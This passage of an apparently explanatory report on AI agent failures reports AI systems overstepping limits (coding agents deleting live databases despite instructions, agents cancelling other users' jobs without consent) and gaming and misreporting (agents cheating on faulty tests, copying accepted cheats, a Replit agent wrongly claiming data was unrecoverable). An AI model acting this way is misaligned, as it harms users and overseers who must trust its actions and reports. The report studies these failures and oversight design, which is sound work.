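Some runs used a single agent, and others used a manager agent that divided the work among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. Stronger models had larger gaps on this task, but that pattern did not hold on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other four models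 had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does its own part and nobody looks after the whole. Teams tested the finished software less often, noticed fewer dangerous results, and fixed fewer of those they noticed. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained much less on the news task. The analysis also depends on another AI model's reading of the transcripts.

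Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the single agent's level.

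The researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard, but a hospital accountant might prefer the team's cheaper software. With fatal cases at stake, the savings hardly seem to justify a 59-point drop. The researchers tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

### One agent for each person

When agents work for different people and no one is in charge of them all, nobody can appoint a safety lead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everybody. It tested five models in 77 scenarios involving something in short supply. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a deadline for adding their changes to a program, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and friends shared a food order or a booking.

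| Shared resource and measure | Model | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Programming deadline: share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls: patients handled successfully | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
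| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

The separate agents in the table could message each other, but in the computing scenarios many did nothing. As groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a measure of total output would have rewarded behaviour that the other users would reasonably resent.

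More communication between agents wasn't always better. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other outperformed those that could, by 81% to 70%, probably in part because they still shared patients' notes. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to get a timely appointment for an urgent patient whose details had arrived in pieces, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

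The friends' orders failed because of timing. In nearly every run, the agent that placed the order had been sent the crucial request, such as a friend asking for only a side dish. But in a third to a half of runs, the message was still unread when the agent paid. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the Opus 5 failures, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages. The agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the same cases were rerun without the block.

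Simple instructions also helped at the clinic. When every agent was told to book a visit that day and to act on information from relatives, the Opus 5 groups succeeded 95% of the time, more often than a shared agent without those instructions. The weakness therefore isn't inherent in having many agents, but each setting needed a different remedy and someone in a position to apply it. A single shared agent is only a partial solution, because rival companies won't give it their secrets and its failure would affect everyone who relies on it.

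### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, defined here as cheating to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Agents received programming problems with one incorrect test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

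These are the results for the model that Vaid tested most, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but rejected work stayed in the shared record, where other agents could copy it. A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

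A third of agents in new teams cheated before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A company therefore can't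 tell whether cheating will spread among its agents without testing the group it plans to use.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The researchers designed these experiments to make failure likely. One team set goals that no software could meet, another made resources scarce in every scenario, and Vaid planted most of the first cheats. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would fail in an ordinary office. Deployed agents may also face conditions that these tests left out, such as months of continuous work or groups that mix several companies' models. Even so, one agent's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a group will behave, because the same model gave very different results when only the other agents changed.

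There is little field evidence about groups of language-model agents. Paliskara and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face and a swarm of OpenAI agents that took over a public wiki. It isn't clear that interaction between the agents caused either incident, since single models also broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests.

The better evidence concerns simpler software. It includes the Flash Crash and the German petrol market, which Hammond and colleagues use as a case of collusion. The economist Stephanie Assad and her colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that seemed to have adopted it, but only where they had competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it, as one would expect if the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. The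 finding is strong but indirect, because the economists had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices.

Both examples come from markets that record prices minute by minute, yet the SEC still needed three months to assemble the share-trading data for a crash that lasted minutes. Few companies keep comparable records of what their agents tell each other, so the small number of known failures is weak evidence that such failures are rare.

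## What makes a failure hard to reverse

Share prices recovered quickly after the Flash Crash, but some investors did not get their money back. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades because their prices were over 60% away from the shares' prices moments earlier. The rule did not cover investors who had sold at half price, so they had to accept the loss.

Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo the effects of a failure or withdraw a component. It involves three separate questions: can anybody undo the harm, can the deployer withdraw the component, and can the service run without it? Three invented failures at the electricity company get different answers:

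| Failure | Can anybody undo the harm? | Can the company withdraw the component? | Can the service run without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billing model overcharges 40,000 customers | Yes, with refunds | Yes, in minutes | Yes, the old billing software still works |
| The optimiser causes a blackout, and a patient on a home ventilator dies | No | Yes, one setting returns it to giving advice | Yes, staff can still write a schedule |
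| The forecaster is 3% too low all winter, so the company buys expensive power at short notice | Mostly, since the loss is money | Not before spring, because gas buying and maintenance depend on it | Only with a larger reserve |

### A quick stop and a slow recovery

A fallback is another way of keeping a service going, often by hand, when somebody switches a component off. Its value shows up in a simple formula:

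total harm = rate of harm × (time to stop + time to restore)

Suppose the optimiser starts sending bad adjustments, and 10,000 homes lose power until the company has a working schedule again. Staff who can still plan by hand need 90 minutes to write one. If nobody can still plan by hand, the company has to wait 72 hours for the developer to repair the optimiser.

| Manual fallback | Time to stop | Time to restore | Home-hours without power |
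|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 20,000 |
| Yes | None | 90 minutes | 15,000 |
| No | 30 minutes | 72 hours | 725,000 |
| No | None | 72 hours | 720,000 |

An instant off switch saves 5,000 home-hours with or without the fallback. The fallback saves 705,000.

Losing the fallback can also make the off switch useless. Suppose the faulty optimiser leaves only 2,000 homes without power while it runs. Keeping it on until the repair would cause 144,000 home-hours of outage, and switching it off would cause 720,000, so the staff would be right to leave it on even though they know it is faulty and the switch works.

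The formula assumes that harm builds at a steady rate, which is often wrong. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the damage by acting further on it. Harm can also speed up after the stop, for instance when hospital generators run out of fuel.

Sometimes the damage depends on how long it takes to stop the system. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, about $10 million a minute. Technicians had failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, and old code there sent out a flood of unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old code on those too.

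### Obstacles to going back

Nobody can reverse a death or an explosion, and the law makes some transactions nearly as permanent. Payment systems treat a settled payment as final so that the recipient can safely spend the money. Courts and parliaments can undo other legal acts, but only in part. In 2024 the British Parliament quashed the convictions of hundreds of subpostmasters at once, but by then some had served prison sentences and others had died.

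Wrong records are hard to correct because other systems copy them. Suppose the forecaster fills gaps in customers' meter readings with estimates, and for two months the estimates are too high. The billing software uses them, a debt collector receives the unpaid bills, and the company trains next year's forecaster on the same readings. Correcting the original table doesn't correct the bills, the debt collector's records or the training data. Backups may not help. If the company keeps them for 30 days, every one contains the error by the time anybody notices. Even if an older backup existed, restoring it would erase two months of real payments.

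The people who used to do the work may have retired or moved to other jobs. Training replacements takes months, and those who stayed may be out of practice (a later section discusses studies of skill loss).

Neighbouring processes may also have changed to suit the component. The forecaster's accuracy let the company cut its reserve to 60 MW. The old formula, based on temperature and the day of the week, might be off by 5%, which is 90 MW when demand is 1,800 MW. The company could reinstall that formula in minutes but couldn't safely use it until it found more reserve.

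Contracts can tie a deployer to a component for years, and a supplier may hold the deployer's data in a format that no rival can read. Laws can make switching easier. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers start moving to another provider with no more than two months' notice.

Competition is harder to deal with, because it affects even a company that could withdraw the component immediately. Suppose the electricity company's profit is 3% of its revenue, and the optimiser saves it 2% of revenue. If it is the only company to give up the optimiser, it loses two-thirds of its profit while its rivals lose nothing. But if a regulator makes every company give it up, they can all raise prices to cover the cost. Managers may therefore refuse to withdraw it first, even if they would accept a withdrawal that applied to every company.

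### Databases that AI agents deleted

Coding agents have deleted live data several times since 2025, and whether the data could be recovered depended mostly on backups. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it using the restore function.

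That same month, Google's Gemini command-line tool destroyed a product manager's test files, and he could not recover them. A command to create a folder had failed, but the tool continued as if the folder existed, and each file it tried to move there overwrote the one before.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, along with the backups, which were stored on the same volume. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). It responded by deleting the volume, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless somebody asked for them.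 Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion took nine seconds.

An AI coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The deletion was so quick that a faster off switch would not have helped. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers could not operate their businesses without the service. His staff helped them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

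Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, at first indicated that it could not recover anything. Within days it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware, but PocketOS and its customers could not get back the 30 hours they had lost. Railway also widened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Such a delay makes an otherwise irreversible command reversible and requires only two more days of storage.

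The data survived where somebody had a copy the agent did not destroy. PocketOS's own backups failed because they were on the same volume as the database, so one command could delete both. These accounts come from people who chose to publicise them, so they don't show how often agents delete data or how often it stays lost. Deletion is easy to notice. If the agent had instead changed one in every 500 rental prices, months might have passed before anyone noticed, and by then the errors would have been in the backups too.

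### Removing Claude from the US Defense Department

A deployer may also have to withdraw a model that has not failed. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and contractors had built it into products for the government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From late 2025 the Defense Department insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

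On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that the Pentagon had six months to comply. According to CBS News, the systems affected included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

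The deadline then slipped twice. It was originally 27 August, six months from the order. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The March memo also allowed exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Any unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

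Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use for operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 1 May, the department signed agreements with seven other AI companies for its classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

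Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the move off Anthropic's models was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. On 10 September he put it at about 90% (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven, a system from the contractor Palantir that supports intelligence analysis and targeting, had changed models months earlier. In October, Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

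The government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, and two courts disagreed about whether it had acted lawfully. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. She also found that Anthropic had no back door into models already deployed in national security systems.

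MeriTalk reported that in April the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, which kept Anthropic out of Defense Department contracts. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing some military work. In October, 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling threatened all defence contractors, according to a later article by Vincent. Neither court made the department keep Claude, and Lin stated that the department was free to choose another supplier, so the removal went ahead regardless of which side was winning in court.

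On the available evidence, the department removed a widely used model in a little over seven months. Michael and Palantir both had reasons to describe the change as smooth. Parameter, a less reliable source, reported during the move that some staff had gone back to Excel for work that Claude used to do, that Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, and that several contractors were delaying the change. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

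The conditions were also favourable, because Claude kept working during the move, Anthropic had offered to help with the removal, and rival models were on sale. If somebody had found a dangerous flaw in Claude in March, the department would have had to choose between using a flawed model during military operations and switching it off more than a month before it could begin to install another. The department also replaced one company's AI with other companies' AI, so the episode doesn't show whether the same work could continue without AI.

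### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a general form of this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

One of his examples was lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and car makers then designed engines that needed it. Removing the lead later meant changing both the fuel and the cars, and Britain did not end general sales of leaded petrol until 2000.

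A service may take much longer to recover than its software takes to fix. Software is easier to change than engines, since a company can often reinstall last week's version of a program in minutes, while replacing a country's cars takes well over a decade. But when CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes in July 2024, many of the computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Going back to an older version can also increase the damage, as it did at Knight Capital, and the older version of a model that runs on the developer's computers may no longer be available.

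Another reply is that organisations adopt AI gradually, so they can learn about its dangers before they depend on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption is especially slow where safety is at stake. The electricity company could let the optimiser control two power stations for a winter before adding the rest, and would probably find many faults while they were easy to fix.

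Gradual adoption helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Defence agencies had used Claude for only about two years when the removal order came, and the Pentagon had no replacement ready. Small steps can also make it hard to notice when going back becomes difficult. The electricity company might lose its schedulers one by one as they retire, without anybody deciding to give up the fallback. Pendleton and colleagues expect changing course to become prohibitively costly as AI spreads through critical infrastructure.

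Collingridge's dilemma therefore seems weaker for AI models that have close substitutes than it was for leaded petrol. It is strongest where deployers have let the alternative disappear. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping other options open, even when doing so has drawbacks, rather than relying on better prediction.

The electricity company could follow this advice by planning by hand for one day a month, with extra reserve. Suppose this costs £20,000 a day, or £240,000 a year. If the three-day failure described earlier would otherwise happen once in 20 years, the practice saves an average of about 35,000 home-hours a year, at roughly £7 each. If it would happen once in 100 years, each home-hour saved costs about £34. Practising avoids part of the dilemma because the company doesn't need to foresee which fault will disable the optimiser. But managers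 see the £240,000 in every budget and can only guess how often the failure would happen, so the practice days are easy to cut.

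## What people need in order to intervene

Practice at planning by hand helps the electricity company only if someone decides in time to switch to manual planning. Intervening means changing what an automated system is doing or correcting what it has done.

People can intervene by approving each action before it takes effect, as the control room did when it checked every schedule. The system then works no faster than its staff, and someone who needs two minutes for each decision can approve 30 an hour. People can also supervise the system as it acts and interrupt it if needed, as the control room did once the optimiser was adjusting power stations directly. This is much faster, but an error takes effect unless somebody catches it. Finally, people can restore the service after it has failed, which often requires skills they don't use on ordinary days, such as restarting power stations in the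 right order.

### Six conditions

An intervention succeeds only if the people responsible can do all of the following:

- Notice the fault. The control-room screen has to show that the reserve is shrinking, not only that the forecast was accurate last month.
- Understand it well enough to choose an action that helps.
- Act on their own authority. An operator who needs a director's permission to overrule the optimiser may not reach one at six in the evening.
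- Use a means that works. A switch is useless if its signal travels over the network that has just failed.
- Finish in time.
- Move the system to a safe state, where harm stops growing, or at least to a fallback.

If each of the six conditions held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 74% of the time. In practice they tend to fail together. For example, a fault that sets off 300 alarms hides the important one, makes diagnosis harder and uses up time.

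An earlier section gave a time limit for a single command. People who have to work out what is wrong need a longer version:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Suppose the optimiser causes a blackout, and a patient's home ventilator has a battery that lasts four hours. Staff notice at once, then take 30 minutes to find the cause, 20 to agree on a remedy and 90 to write a schedule by hand. The power returns after 140 minutes, 100 minutes before the battery runs out. If finding the cause takes three hours instead, the power returns 50 minutes after the battery runs out. A faster switch would hardly help, because it shortens only the last step.

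### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million involved conventional trading software, with no AI in it. It is still a good test of the six conditions because the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what staff could see and do. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

Knight's new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once started a program called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The program was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and didn't retest Power Peg. On the one server that lacked the new software, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades while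 trying to fill 212 customer orders.

| Condition | Did Knight meet it? |
|---|---|
| Notice | Partly. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff did see a large position building up. |
| Understand | No. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from. |
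| Authority | Unclear. Knight had no procedure to tell staff when to disconnect a faulty system. |
| Means | Partly. Staff could have disconnected the system, but nothing stopped it automatically. |
| Time | No. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute while staff searched for the cause. |
| Safe state | Yes. A disconnected system sends no more orders, though Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. |

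After the first email, Knight had 89 minutes to correct the error at almost no cost. But Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read such messages. The screen staff used to monitor the firm's positions also had no alarms, didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of more than $6 billion.

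The technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software, presumably because people usually suspect the newest change first, but without it the flag started Power Peg on the other seven servers too.

If Knight's staff had disconnected the system before diagnosing the fault, the losses would have stopped before the slowest step, diagnosis, began. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the total to about $50 million. But the system handled 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, and an employee who disconnected it over a false alarm would have had to justify the decision. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading, so it knew how to avoid leaving the decision to a technician under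 pressure.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road. On the day of the fire, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

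Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars kept working for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and staff or emergency crews had to move them after the rest.

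*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. An ambulance sent at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car. At 5:28, staff asked Waymo to move it, and at 5:55 they were still asking for an arrival time. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The agency admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff recorded only some of the incidents.

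Waymo learned of the fault one car at a time, through requests that each concerned a single junction. It had no alert for a sudden rise in requests and no way to tell the whole fleet that a district had lost power, though it has since added both. The dispatchers who most needed the cars to move had no authority over them and could only telephone and ask. According to the county's transport authority, the SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the backup channel failed for the same reason as the main one.

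A stopped car may be safe for its passenger, but it can block a fire engine. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m., because cars already in traffic still had to get through dark junctions to reach a kerb or depot.

California has since set rules on who can intervene and how quickly companies must respond. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, but the cars may take much longer to leave if the street is jammed. The state can also intervene against a company. In November 2026, it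 banned Waymo from state freeways as an "imminent hazard", though the company could still use other roads, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

Waymo's remedy includes having its cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively, with fewer requests for confirmation. This removes a human check whose value outsiders can't easily judge. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Remote workers also make mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a worker gave it wrong information. All seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

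### Staffing for a surge

A system that works every day can fail in an hour. Suppose a fleet sends 600 requests an hour and each takes a remote worker one minute. Handling them would keep ten people busy all the time, and the company needs a few more because requests arrive unevenly. With twelve people, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 13 seconds.

Now a power cut multiplies the requests by ten. The company needs 100 people just to keep up. If it has ten, they answer 600 requests in the first hour while 5,400 pile up, which is another nine hours' work. The real backlog would be smaller, since some cars would find their own way through, but the junctions would be blocked long before the queue cleared. (These numbers are invented, as Waymo has not published how many requests it received.)

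Requests for help surge when a district loses power because all the cars there run into difficulty at once, while a staffing plan based on average demand assumes that they do so independently. In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). An analysis for the California Legislature describes a bill, SB 1246, that proposed at least one worker for every five cars, which would mean at least 600 workers for the same fleet. Missy Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

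Most of those 600 people would have little to do on a normal day. Employing them would be expensive, and the inactivity may dull their attention (the next section covers the experiments). Reducing the surge of requests is probably cheaper than staffing for it. A message that a whole district has lost power can replace hundreds of separate requests, and a company that starts parking its cars at 2 p.m. has fewer to help at 5 p.m. Both measures depend on somebody recognising early that the requests have one cause.

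### Systems that cannot simply stop

Knight could have disconnected its system. Many others have no state in which people can leave them while they think:

| System | What happens if it stops | What people can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at a gate | Passengers wait | Nothing more is necessary |
| Aircraft in flight | It cannot stop | Land before the fuel runs out |
| Hospital | Patients get worse | Postpone planned operations, redirect ambulances and work on paper |
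| Electricity grid | The stop is itself a blackout | Cut off some districts to save the rest |

The ground stop of November 2026 worked because most aircraft fell into the first row of the table. For systems in the other rows, the actions in the last column only delay the harm. A hospital can run on paper for a day, but after a week it will have postponed operations that patients urgently need. A grid is also slow to restart after a blackout, because most power stations need outside electricity to start up. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, Spain's grid operator took about 15 hours to restore its network.

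If a system can be stopped safely, staff can stop it first and find out afterwards what went wrong. But in a hospital or on a power grid, the fallback has to be working before anyone switches off the faulty component.

### When the process is spread over many machines

Switching off the component that started a failure doesn't always end it. For example, 50,000 AI agents might all set their owners' car chargers to start at 2 a.m., when electricity is cheapest. If staff spot the coming surge at 1:50 a.m. and switch off the software that sets the prices, the surge will still happen, because the chargers already have their instructions. To prevent it, staff would have ten minutes to reach 50,000 devices that belong to other people.

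An agent may also have handed parts of its task to other agents, which carry on without it. Many computing services automatically restart any program that stops, so shutting down an agent may just start a new copy of it. There may also be no single person or organisation that can stop the whole process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines control as the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand AI's behaviour and interrupt it. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure this. But the definition fits the charger example, where neither the company that controls the prices nor the customers who control the agents can control the surge.

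A stop works better at a point that every action has to pass through. The exchange's pause in the Flash Crash was such a stop, because every E-Mini trade went through the exchange. For the chargers, that point might be the local substation, although switching it off would also cut power to homes.

Permissions that expire are a gentler method. If a charger could draw full power only with a permission that the company renewed every ten minutes, staff could end a surge by not renewing it. But a broken internet connection would then leave people with empty batteries in the morning.

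### AI agents as first responders

Software companies keep engineers on call to respond when a service fails. In 2026 Boris Tane argued that AI agents should take over as first responders. As Hochstein (2026) describes the proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the agents would investigate and repair failures themselves, and would call an engineer only for a truly new kind of problem. Tane has founded a company on this idea, though he doubts that most teams will adopt it.

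Much of the case for using agents to respond to outages rests on time. An engineer who wakes at 3 a.m. may need 15 minutes to reach a keyboard and make sense of the alarm, while an agent can start reading the records within seconds. Many outages are routine, and for the rest, the agent would have already collected the evidence for the engineer. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, accepts that agents will probably fix many outages and that a controller for a complex system has to be complex itself.

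Hochstein's objection concerns outages that an agent can't fix. To be useful, the agent needs permission to change live systems without asking. He expects that one day it will make a difficult fault worse while trying to repair it, and that people will join only after several failed attempts. They will then have to deal with both the original fault and the effects of the agent's repairs, while the agent may still be making changes. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, because he thinks their behaviour will become harder to predict. His example is the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would.

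People also make outages worse, as Knight's technicians did, so we have to compare imperfect people with imperfect agents. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year and its engineers fix each in an hour, or 100 hours in total. Agents would fix 95 of them in five minutes each, but make the other five so much worse that each lasts six hours. The total would fall to about 38 hours. If one of those five instead lasted a week, the total would rise to about 200 hours. The choice between engineers and agents therefore depends heavily on the rare worst case. Hochstein makes a prediction about that case but gives no figures.

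Tane's plan also requires an agent to recognise when a task is beyond its ability. Too many requests for help can overwhelm the people who answer them, as happened at Waymo. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database made the opposite error by acting without asking anyone.

An engineer who arrives late will also depend on the agent's account of what happened. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot explained its own failures with about 90% accuracy, and the explanations helped inexperienced users correct the failures. But Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than an alarm with no explanation, and compare it to two pressure gauges that gave conflicting readings at Three Mile Island.

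A company could get much of the benefit of agents and limit the danger by letting them investigate anything but change only what people can easily change back. It would have to apply that rule carefully, because returning to the previous version sounds reversible but made matters worse at Knight. The company could also have the agent call an engineer after ten minutes or two failed repairs, whichever comes first. Engineers also need a way to withdraw all the agents' permissions at once, through a system the agents can't alter. Otherwise, the engineers and agents may spend the outage undoing each other's repairs.

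## How well people oversee automated systems in practice

If AI agents call an engineer only after their own repairs fail, the engineer will see only hard outages and get little practice on easy ones. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that automation can make an operator's job harder because it takes away the easy parts and leaves the rare, difficult ones.

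### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. But the operators still have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own correction. Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing at that moment. In manually run plants, staff might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

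Air France flight 447 is an extreme case. In June 2009 ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

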